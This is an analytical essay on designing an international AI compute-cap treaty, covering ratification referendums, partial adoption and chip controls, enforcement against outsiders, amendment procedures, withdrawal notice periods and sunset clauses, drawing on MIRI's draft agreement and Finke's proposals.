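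Voters in a referendum answer yes or no to the whole text, so after a rejection the government has to find out what they disliked. Suppose 52% of Dutch voters reject the cap, and a survey finds that a quarter of them, or 13% of all voters, object only to inspectors at ASML. If an exemption persuaded one in five of that group and nobody else changed sides, the cap would win with 50.6%. If no single term explained the result, the government should treat the vote as an objection of principle. Asking again without a real change would take months and give voters good reason to feel ignored.

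### Is it safe to go ahead without everyone?

A common argument against partial adoption is that it slows cautious countries while reckless ones overtake them. MIRI describes this argument in a November 2025 post and largely accepts the danger. It expects countries outside the agreement to attract researchers who want to continue banned work, undercut companies that bear the cost of compliance, and make members pay for monitoring them. The cost of monitoring might make smaller countries hesitate to join, because they have less money and weaker intelligence services.

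MIRI nevertheless considers partial adoption workable if members control the supply of chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would allow only members to own or operate AI chips that, if unsupervised, could contribute to superintelligence. Members would also ban their citizens and companies from assisting prohibited research abroad. They would get access to the coalition's computers for permitted uses, and poorer members would get help with the costs. Non-members could be banned from selling their AI services to members. MIRI also expects non-members' existing chips to wear out.

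Denying chips to an outsider would slow it considerably but not stop it indefinitely. Suppose an outsider has 1% of the computing power it needs for a dangerous model and loses a fifth of its chips each year. If better algorithms triple what each remaining chip can achieve every year, its effective computing power still grows 2.4 times a year (0.8 × 3), and it has enough for the model in a little over five years. These numbers are invented, and the treaty's ban on research might slow the improvement in algorithms. Chip controls therefore need the research ban, and members would have to use the time they gained to make AI safer.

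MIRI's comparison with nuclear weapons gives less reason for optimism than its conclusion suggests. Its post says participation should ideally be at least as wide as in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the draft notes that India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons outside that treaty and that North Korea did so after leaving it. If one superintelligence project is enough to cause a catastrophe, an AI agreement with a similar record would have failed. The post also presents sanctions on North Korea as a good example of how to treat a country that defies the rules, although the draft concedes that they did not stop its weapons programme.

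Finke assumes that some countries stay outside the agreement, but he considers this pessimistic and thinks the members would probably press every country capable of hosting frontier development to sign. He also suggests that an outsider with a realistic chance of overtaking the members might count as a "fundamental change of circumstances", which can justify leaving a treaty under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention. But that article applies to changes the parties did not foresee. Negotiators who expected outsiders to catch up would have trouble relying on it, so they should state in the treaty what happens if one does.

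Other writers would begin with a willing coalition that might not include either superpower. In one such proposal, presented by Eva B on the online forum LessWrong, middle powers would restrict trade in AI hardware and software with countries that stayed out, and increase the penalties as those countries did more dangerous research. The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of both the world's economic output and its population. The EU and India together would roughly meet both conditions.

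Under this plan, nobody has to wait for Washington or Beijing, and the EU could put real pressure on both through ASML. But at first the coalition would restrain almost none of the world's frontier training, and its members would be punishing their largest trading partners. The United States could retaliate against the whole group while quietly offering one member an exemption. The coalition might do better to prepare inspection methods and common export rules first, and impose penalties only once it was large enough to withstand retaliation.

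*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) describes a similar choice about whom to invite to AI summits. Open participation avoids the criticism that a small club of rich countries is deciding for everyone, but large meetings are hard to manage. For a compute cap, it seems better to start with a small group that includes the United States and China, as long as others can join later on known terms. A small group without those two countries is mainly useful for putting pressure on them.

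### What members may do to outsiders

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty can't bind an outside state without its consent, which limits what a coalition can demand. An outsider that trained a model above the cap would not be breaking the treaty, however dangerous the model was. Under Article 38, a treaty rule can become binding on outsiders as customary law, but usually only after many states have followed it because they consider it legally required. This process is slow compared with AI, which changes every few months.

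The parties can offer benefits to outside states more easily than they can impose duties on them. Under Article 36, an outside state is presumed to accept a right given to it, and it must respect any conditions attached. The parties could offer every country warnings about dangerous models, or access to supervised computers if it let inspectors see how it used them.

Members can also refuse to sell chips to an outsider, because refusing to trade does not make the outsider a party to the agreement. They would have to check their trade treaties, which limit such restrictions, although many contain exceptions for national security. MIRI notes that its draft does not oblige members to enforce the ban against outsiders, though it does require them to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures by other members.

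Those measures could eventually include force. Under Article XII of the draft, members would normally begin with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those failed, or in an emergency, a member with credible evidence of a superintelligence project could sabotage it electronically, seize its chips or bomb the site. The attacker would have to explain its target publicly and stop once the threat had ended, and it could not occupy territory permanently. The Executive Council would then review the attack.

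The draft bases this on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs". Training a model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. Article 2(4) forbids force against another state's territory or independence, though the Security Council can authorise exceptions. *Predictive Defense Systems and Pre-Emptive Strikes under International Law*, a guide by the law firm ARROWS, explains that treaties do not settle whether pre-emptive strikes are legal, and that the arguments depend on whether the threat is imminent and force is necessary and proportionate. A training run that might produce a catastrophic system in a year would be a difficult case. Grimal and Pollard (2022), in *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity*, defend allowing AI systems to authorise force against grave threats that are not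 yet imminent, but they call their own position highly provocative.

Cyber sabotage is somewhat easier to defend legally. According to the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, most cyber operations probably fall below the level of a use of force, though other rules on how states treat each other still apply.

Members can't settle the matter by agreement among themselves. Under the draft, they agree not to treat a permitted attack as a provocation, but an outsider hasn't agreed to this and could treat it as an act of war. Members' duties under the UN Charter also prevail over any conflicting treaty, under Article 103. The Security Council could authorise force, but Russia has a veto. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists Russia, Iran, North Korea and Belarus among the countries that have consistently opposed UN resolutions on AI. Voting against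 a resolution doesn't prove that a country would reject a treaty, but Russia and North Korea have nuclear weapons, and bombing their data centres could start the kind of war the draft is supposed to prevent.

An attack on data centres would be physically possible in many other places. Brookings' *The National Security Implications of Building Frontier AI Data Centers Overseas* describes Iranian drone strikes that damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East in March 2026, and notes that such buildings are costly to hide and often vulnerable. But an outsider with spare chips could rebuild within months, so bombing would be a poor substitute for controlling the chip supply.

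Threatening force to obtain a signature would be self-defeating, because Article 52 of the Vienna Convention makes a treaty void if it was procured by threatening or using force in violation of the UN Charter. Economic pressure does not void a treaty under the article, although governments disagreed about whether it should when they negotiated the Convention.

### Writing the fallback in advance

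Negotiators can settle much of this before anyone votes. The treaty could list the terms that a state may reject without losing membership, and specify what the state must do instead. It could give a government 60 days after a rejection to explain its objection. For non-members, it could include a standard form for accepting export controls in writing and set a date after which members stop selling them AI chips. A government with a slow parliament should get longer than one that has refused, or members will stop selling chips to a country that is trying to join.

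Fallback rules like these save time and make it harder for a refuser to demand a special deal. They also let legislators see what their country would lose if they voted no, and if the loss is small, more of them will vote no. Suppose membership is worth 10 to the Netherlands, factory inspections reduce that by 3, and staying out completely is worth 2. If the only alternative is staying out, the Netherlands does better by accepting inspections, since 7 is more than 2. If the fallback gives it every benefit without the inspections, it does better by rejecting them, since it then gets 10.

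The fallback should therefore be worse than full acceptance but better than staying out. Suppose the Dutch had to pay for the substitute checks and wait longer for new AI chips, which together lowered the fallback's value by 4, to 6. The Dutch government would then accept inspections, worth 7, if it could win the vote, and otherwise take the fallback, because staying out is worth only 2.

The same offer could be dangerous if it were open to every country for every kind of inspection. A government that valued membership at 10 but lost 5 from data-centre inspections would prefer the fallback too. If that government were China, the United States could no longer check whether China was keeping to the cap. Negotiators also have to guess these values, and governments will exaggerate their objections to get a better fallback.

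A fallback should therefore cover only terms the treaty can do without, such as inspections of equipment factories if counting parts works. The treaty should give the United States and China no alternative to the cap and data-centre inspections. Their legislators would then know that rejecting either term meant no agreement.

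## How can an agreement be changed after ratification as AI advances?

Even if all 33 governments ratify the compute cap, it will soon be out of date. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, then three years later a developer that stayed within a cap of 10²⁵ operations could train a model that would have needed 2.7 × 10²⁶ operations when the cap began. Governments therefore need a way to lower the cap, and eventually to raise it if AI becomes safer.

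An agreement that is hard to change protects the bargain each legislature approved, but it goes out of date quickly as AI advances. Allowing easier changes can keep it current, but may bind a country to terms its legislature never saw.

### Amendment with fresh ratification

Governments ordinarily change an agreement by negotiating an amendment, which each then decides whether to ratify. Under Article 40 of the Vienna Convention, parties that decline keep the old terms. A state that joins later is normally bound by the new terms towards parties that accepted the amendment and by the old terms towards the rest. If the two versions set different compute caps, that state would have to obey the lower one.

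Ratifying an amendment can take so long that it never takes effect. IMO's *Conventions*, a guide by the UN agency that regulates shipping, gives the example of SOLAS, the 1960 treaty on safety at sea. Governments adopted six sets of amendments between 1966 and 1973, but none received enough acceptances to take effect. In 1974 they wrote a new convention that included all the changes. Early shipping treaties usually required two thirds of the parties to accept an amendment, which could be more than the number needed for the treaty itself to take effect. The compute cap would have the same problem under a two-thirds rule if it took effect after 20 ratifications and had 33 parties, because an amendment would need 22 acceptances.

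Some parties to an agreement can change it among themselves. Amending the ICSID Convention, which covers disputes between foreign investors and governments, requires every party's ratification. But IISD describes a proposal for some ICSID members to use Article 41 of the Vienna Convention to create an appeal procedure that would apply only among themselves. Some parties to the compute cap could likewise use Article 41 to lower it among themselves, but not to raise it, because the other parties would lose the restraint they had bargained for.

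### Silence as consent

The 1974 version of SOLAS introduced tacit acceptance, under which an amendment takes effect unless enough governments object. For most of the technical annex, governments normally have two years to object after they adopt a change, though they can shorten this to one. The change fails if more than a third of the parties object, or if the objectors own at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. Otherwise it takes effect six months after the objection period ends for every party except those that objected, according to the treaty text published by i-law. Changes to the main articles still bind only the governments that accept them.

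Amendments to International Maritime Organization (IMO) conventions now generally take effect within 18 to 24 months, according to the IMO, which is quick for a treaty but slow compared with AI progress. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, developers could do five to nine times as much under a fixed compute cap by the time an amendment took effect. A compute treaty would need to give governments only weeks to object to an amendment.

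An AI agreement would also need a different rule for objectors. Shipping rules can still work if a few countries' ships follow older safety standards, but a compute cap can't exempt the United States or China, so an objection from either should stop the change for everyone. Objections from other countries could count towards the third needed to block a change, but those countries would still be bound if it passed.

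Governments may resist tacit acceptance when a change is more than technical. In April 2025 IMO members approved draft rules that would set a fuel standard for ships and charge them for excess greenhouse gas emissions. The rules would amend MARPOL, a treaty on pollution from ships that also uses tacit acceptance. BIMCO (2025), a shipping association, reports that several governments thought an economic measure went beyond the treaty's scope. IMO's lawyers had advised that the parties could add such a measure if they chose.

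At the meeting to adopt the rules that October, the United States proposed "explicit acceptance", under which the rules would take effect only after enough parties told the IMO they accepted them. Governments that did nothing would then have helped the opponents instead of the supporters. Argus Media reported that this could delay the rules by years. The United States had also threatened sanctions and visa restrictions against countries that backed the charge, according to WSOC-TV's *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions*. Global Trade Review's *Momentum on landmark IMO net-zero deal “fading” after talks postponed* reports that members voted 57 to 49, with 21 abstentions, to postpone the decision for a year.

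They postponed it again on 4 December 2026. Gao (2026), in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*, reports that they will negotiate a new text in April 2027 and that the rules would start in 2029, two years later than first planned. IMO Secretary-General Arsenio Dominguez said forcing a decision could make it harder to agree on the detailed guidelines needed to carry out the rules.

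The same committee had no such trouble with a more routine measure, limits on air pollution from ships in the North-East Atlantic. It adopted them in spring 2026, and they enter into force in September 2027, according to inforMARE's *The vote on the IMO's Net-Zero Framework is postponed again* (2026). If lowering a compute cap made a company abandon a model worth billions of dollars, governments would probably fight over it as they fought over the emissions charge, even though it may look like a similar technical change because only a number moves.

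### Annexes and majority adjustments

Many treaties put details in annexes that are easier to change than the main text. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a technical change recommended by the treaty's Executive Council takes effect unless a party objects within 90 days. If one does, a conference of all the parties decides. In 2018, attackers used a Novichok nerve agent against a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England. The parties added Novichoks to the treaty's lists of controlled chemicals, and the change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack.

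The Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals has a stronger procedure, called adjustment, which lets the parties tighten the timetable for any chemical the treaty already controls. If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes a majority of developing countries and a majority of developed countries. An adjustment normally takes effect after six months and binds even the parties that voted against it, so a government that cannot accept it has to leave the treaty.

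The original 1987 text of the Montreal Protocol would have halved the use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Adjustments in 1990 and 1992 turned this into a complete phase-out, by 1996 in developed countries. But adding a new group of chemicals requires an amendment, which countries ratify individually. The parties adopted one for HFC refrigerants in 2016, and the US Senate consented to it only in 2022.

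This division suits a compute cap. The parties could adjust the cap by vote, but would need new ratification to ban a new kind of research or inspect a new kind of building. Legislatures could also limit the adjustments in advance. If they allowed the cap to fall from 10²⁵ to no lower than 10²⁴, the full reduction would offset about two years of algorithmic progress at a threefold annual rate, or about seven months at the 60-fold rate that MIRI considers possible.

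A formula might last longer than a fixed cap. The treaty could lower the cap by two thirds every year unless the parties voted to stop. Each legislature would approve every future reduction when it ratified the treaty, but the cap would become too strict or too loose if algorithms improved at a different rate than the formula assumed.

Review conferences are weaker because they usually can't change a treaty by themselves. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* notes that governments have never amended the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and have adapted it through conferences every five years instead. Those conferences work by consensus, and in 2015 and 2022 they ended without an agreed final document. In MIRI's drafts, the conferences are three years apart. Algorithms could improve 27-fold in that time at the slower rate, so a conference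 would have to review how well the other procedures were working instead of setting the cap itself.

### MIRI's two drafts

MIRI's earlier draft, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and its later paper differ greatly on who may change the treaty.

| Change | Website version | Paper version |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing an amendment | Any party, but a third must support considering it | The Executive Council; other parties can only recommend |
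| Approving an amendment | Every party must accept it | The United States and China must agree |
| Treating silence as consent | Yes, after 90 days, if the Council recommends the amendment | Not needed, because other parties have no vote |
| Emergency change to a training limit | The head of the technical body can make it for 30 days | The same |
| Keeping that change after 30 days | A majority of a 15-member Council | Both the United States and China |

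Under Article XIV of *If Anyone Builds It*, any party could veto an amendment. This protects the original bargain, but it also lets one party block an improvement, such as giving inspectors more power. The 90-day rule reduces the risk that an amendment fails because governments are slow, as happened under the old shipping treaties. The Chemical Weapons Convention applies this rule only to technical changes, but the website version extends it to the treaty's main text. A government whose constitution required a parliamentary vote might have to object just to gain time.

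The numbers are much easier to change in the website version. If Anyone Builds It's *Article III* lets the Council decide by majority when it can't reach consensus, and only ten of its 15 members need to be present, so six votes could be enough to change the training limit. The United States and China would have permanent seats but no veto, so other countries could raise or lower the limit against the wishes of both. Neither the US Senate nor China's leaders would be likely to accept that.

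The paper's version solves this problem by letting the United States and China amend the treaty without other countries' consent. An amendment takes effect as soon as both agree, even if it changes the treaty's purpose or system of government. Brazil, for example, could be bound by terms it never ratified. The paper argues that requiring consensus between the two countries makes the limits resistant to short-term pressure to relax them. That is true if only one of them wants looser limits, but they could also agree to loosen the rules for themselves and keep them strict for others.

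A better rule would let the two countries propose changes to the cap. Each change would apply to every party, including those two countries, unless a third of the parties objected within 60 days. Any entirely new duty would bind only the countries that accepted it.

### Does a change need another vote at home?

Legislatures can approve some future changes when they approve the treaty. New START let the American and Russian governments change its technical protocol without a formal amendment, as long as the change did not affect substantive rights or obligations. Lowering an AI treaty's compute cap tenfold would affect them, so the US Senate would want a vote unless it had already agreed to a range or formula.

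The Clean Air Act shows how Congress could do this. It requires the Environmental Protection Agency to speed up its timetable for phasing out ozone-destroying chemicals if the parties to the Montreal Protocol speed up theirs. But in a 2006 case about the pesticide methyl bromide, a federal appeals court held that another kind of decision by the parties was not law that American courts could enforce. The judges thought treating it as law would raise serious constitutional questions about giving legislative power to an international body.

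A lower compute cap could therefore bind the United States internationally without yet binding American companies. Congress could prevent that gap by requiring a domestic regulator to adopt each new cap within the approved range.

Other legislatures would have less influence over delegated changes. In the EU, the Council decides the EU's position on a treaty body's binding decisions, and the European Parliament is normally only informed. Britain's 2010 law on ratification does not cover decisions made under a treaty unless they amend or replace the treaty. Negotiators could therefore avoid a parliamentary vote in some countries by putting the cap in an annex. A parliament that understood this might demand a narrower range before approving the treaty.

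### When should the limits loosen?

Finke reviewed earlier arms and environmental treaties and found none that specified when the parties would have achieved their aim and could end the agreement. He proposes four criteria for a "relaxation condition", an event that would allow a higher cap. In order of importance, the condition should track the real level of risk, leave governments enough freedom to exit, be easy to verify and have worked in earlier treaties. This order assumes that governments take the risks of AI about as seriously as they took nuclear war in the 1960s and expect large economic benefits from AI.

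He rates seven options:

| Option | Tracks the risk | Preserves sovereignty | Easy to verify | Has precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No recent AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
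| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that the parties write later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

Some of these ratings are debatable. Finke rates the absence of incidents medium for tracking risk and high for verification. But he also says that it may be unclear whether an AI system or its user caused an incident, that someone could stage incidents to keep the cap in place, and that a safe record under the cap might not predict what happens without it.

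Preparedness covers safety research and society's ability to cope with advanced AI. It tracks the risk best, but nobody has yet written a reliable test for it. Finke describes an experiment in which people spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. After the system opened to the public, several people did so within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have raised the cap too soon.

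Finke therefore recommends starting the cap before agreeing on how it should end. A new organisation would spend up to five years working out conditions that addressed rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. The parties would then have to agree on them. If they failed to, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end.

The weakest part of the plan is that the cap expires unless the parties agree to extend it. A government that wanted to resume large training runs could reject every proposed condition and then refuse an extension. The cap would then end even if AI had become more dangerous. Finke himself gives a fixed time limit a low rating for tracking risk. Keeping the cap in place while the parties negotiated would be safer, but some governments would not join without a definite end date.

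### Four months or twelve?

Most treaties let a party leave, as Helfer points out in *Terminating Treaties*. Finke recommends a notice period of four months, based on an imagined race with a country outside the agreement. That country was far behind, but it obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre. The members need to be free of the cap in time to stay ahead. The fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale frontier data centre takes 12 months, but developers have finished one frontier facility in about four, so Finke uses four. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a study of 86 agreements.

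The calculation assumes that members notice the outsider immediately. If they discovered the outsider's site two months late, they would remain under the cap for two months after the site was finished. Finke also assumes that members can't reliably predict or prevent the outsider's progress. If no outsider could catch up, he would leave out the withdrawal clause.

MIRI's drafts require 12 months' notice of withdrawal because they treat the departing country as the danger. Under *Article XV* of the If Anyone Builds It version, that country must let inspectors remove or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment during the year. The paper version has almost the same terms. A country leaving in order to race would have little reason to cooperate. The paper suggests stronger measures, such as letting American and Chinese officials install switches that could permanently shut down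 each other's clusters, but either government might then use its switches in an unrelated dispute.

With a four-month notice period, a member could build data centres legally under the cap, then give notice and leave its rivals little time to respond. With a 12-month period, an outsider could build a data centre in four months and train models for eight before the United States was free to compete. To guard against both dangers, the treaty could normally require a year's notice but let the United States and China jointly suspend the cap sooner if inspectors or intelligence agencies confirmed that an outsider was about to exceed it.

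### Sunset clauses and renewal votes

A sunset clause ends an agreement on a set date unless the parties renew it. This can make a fixed text easier to accept, because a legislature that can't amend the terms knows it will have another chance to reject them.

In this invented example, legislators think there is an even chance that AI is dangerous enough to justify the cap. The cap is worth 2 a year to them if AI is that dangerous and −3 a year if it isn't. A ten-year cap has an expected value of −5, so they reject it. If they can vote again after five years, once they know how dangerous AI is, they accept the same terms. The first five years have an expected value of −2.5, but they renew only if the danger is real, which adds an expected 5 and brings the total to 2.5. The advantage of a second vote disappears if legislators learn nothing in the first five years.

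The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let its parties decide after ratification how long it would last. The United States and the Soviet Union had proposed that it last indefinitely, but Italy and other countries without nuclear weapons objected. The final text provided for a conference after 25 years, at which a majority could extend the treaty for everyone. In 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely, and no country had to ratify it again.

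New START had a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years. The United States and Russia used that extension in 2021, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and the treaty has since expired.

Developers who expect a compute cap to expire can buy chips and plan large training runs for the day it ends. Each renewal also gives both essential parties another chance to veto the cap. If each party independently had a 90% chance of agreeing to any given renewal, the cap would have only a 53% chance of surviving three renewals.

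The USMCA trade agreement offers a useful way to reduce this risk. It lasts 16 years, but the governments first consider an extension after six. If one government declines, they meet every year until the agreement expires, which gives that government ten years to change its mind. Similarly, a compute cap could last ten years, with the first decision on renewal after five. If the US Senate or China's leaders refused, the cap would stay in place for another five years while the two governments tried to negotiate terms both could accept.
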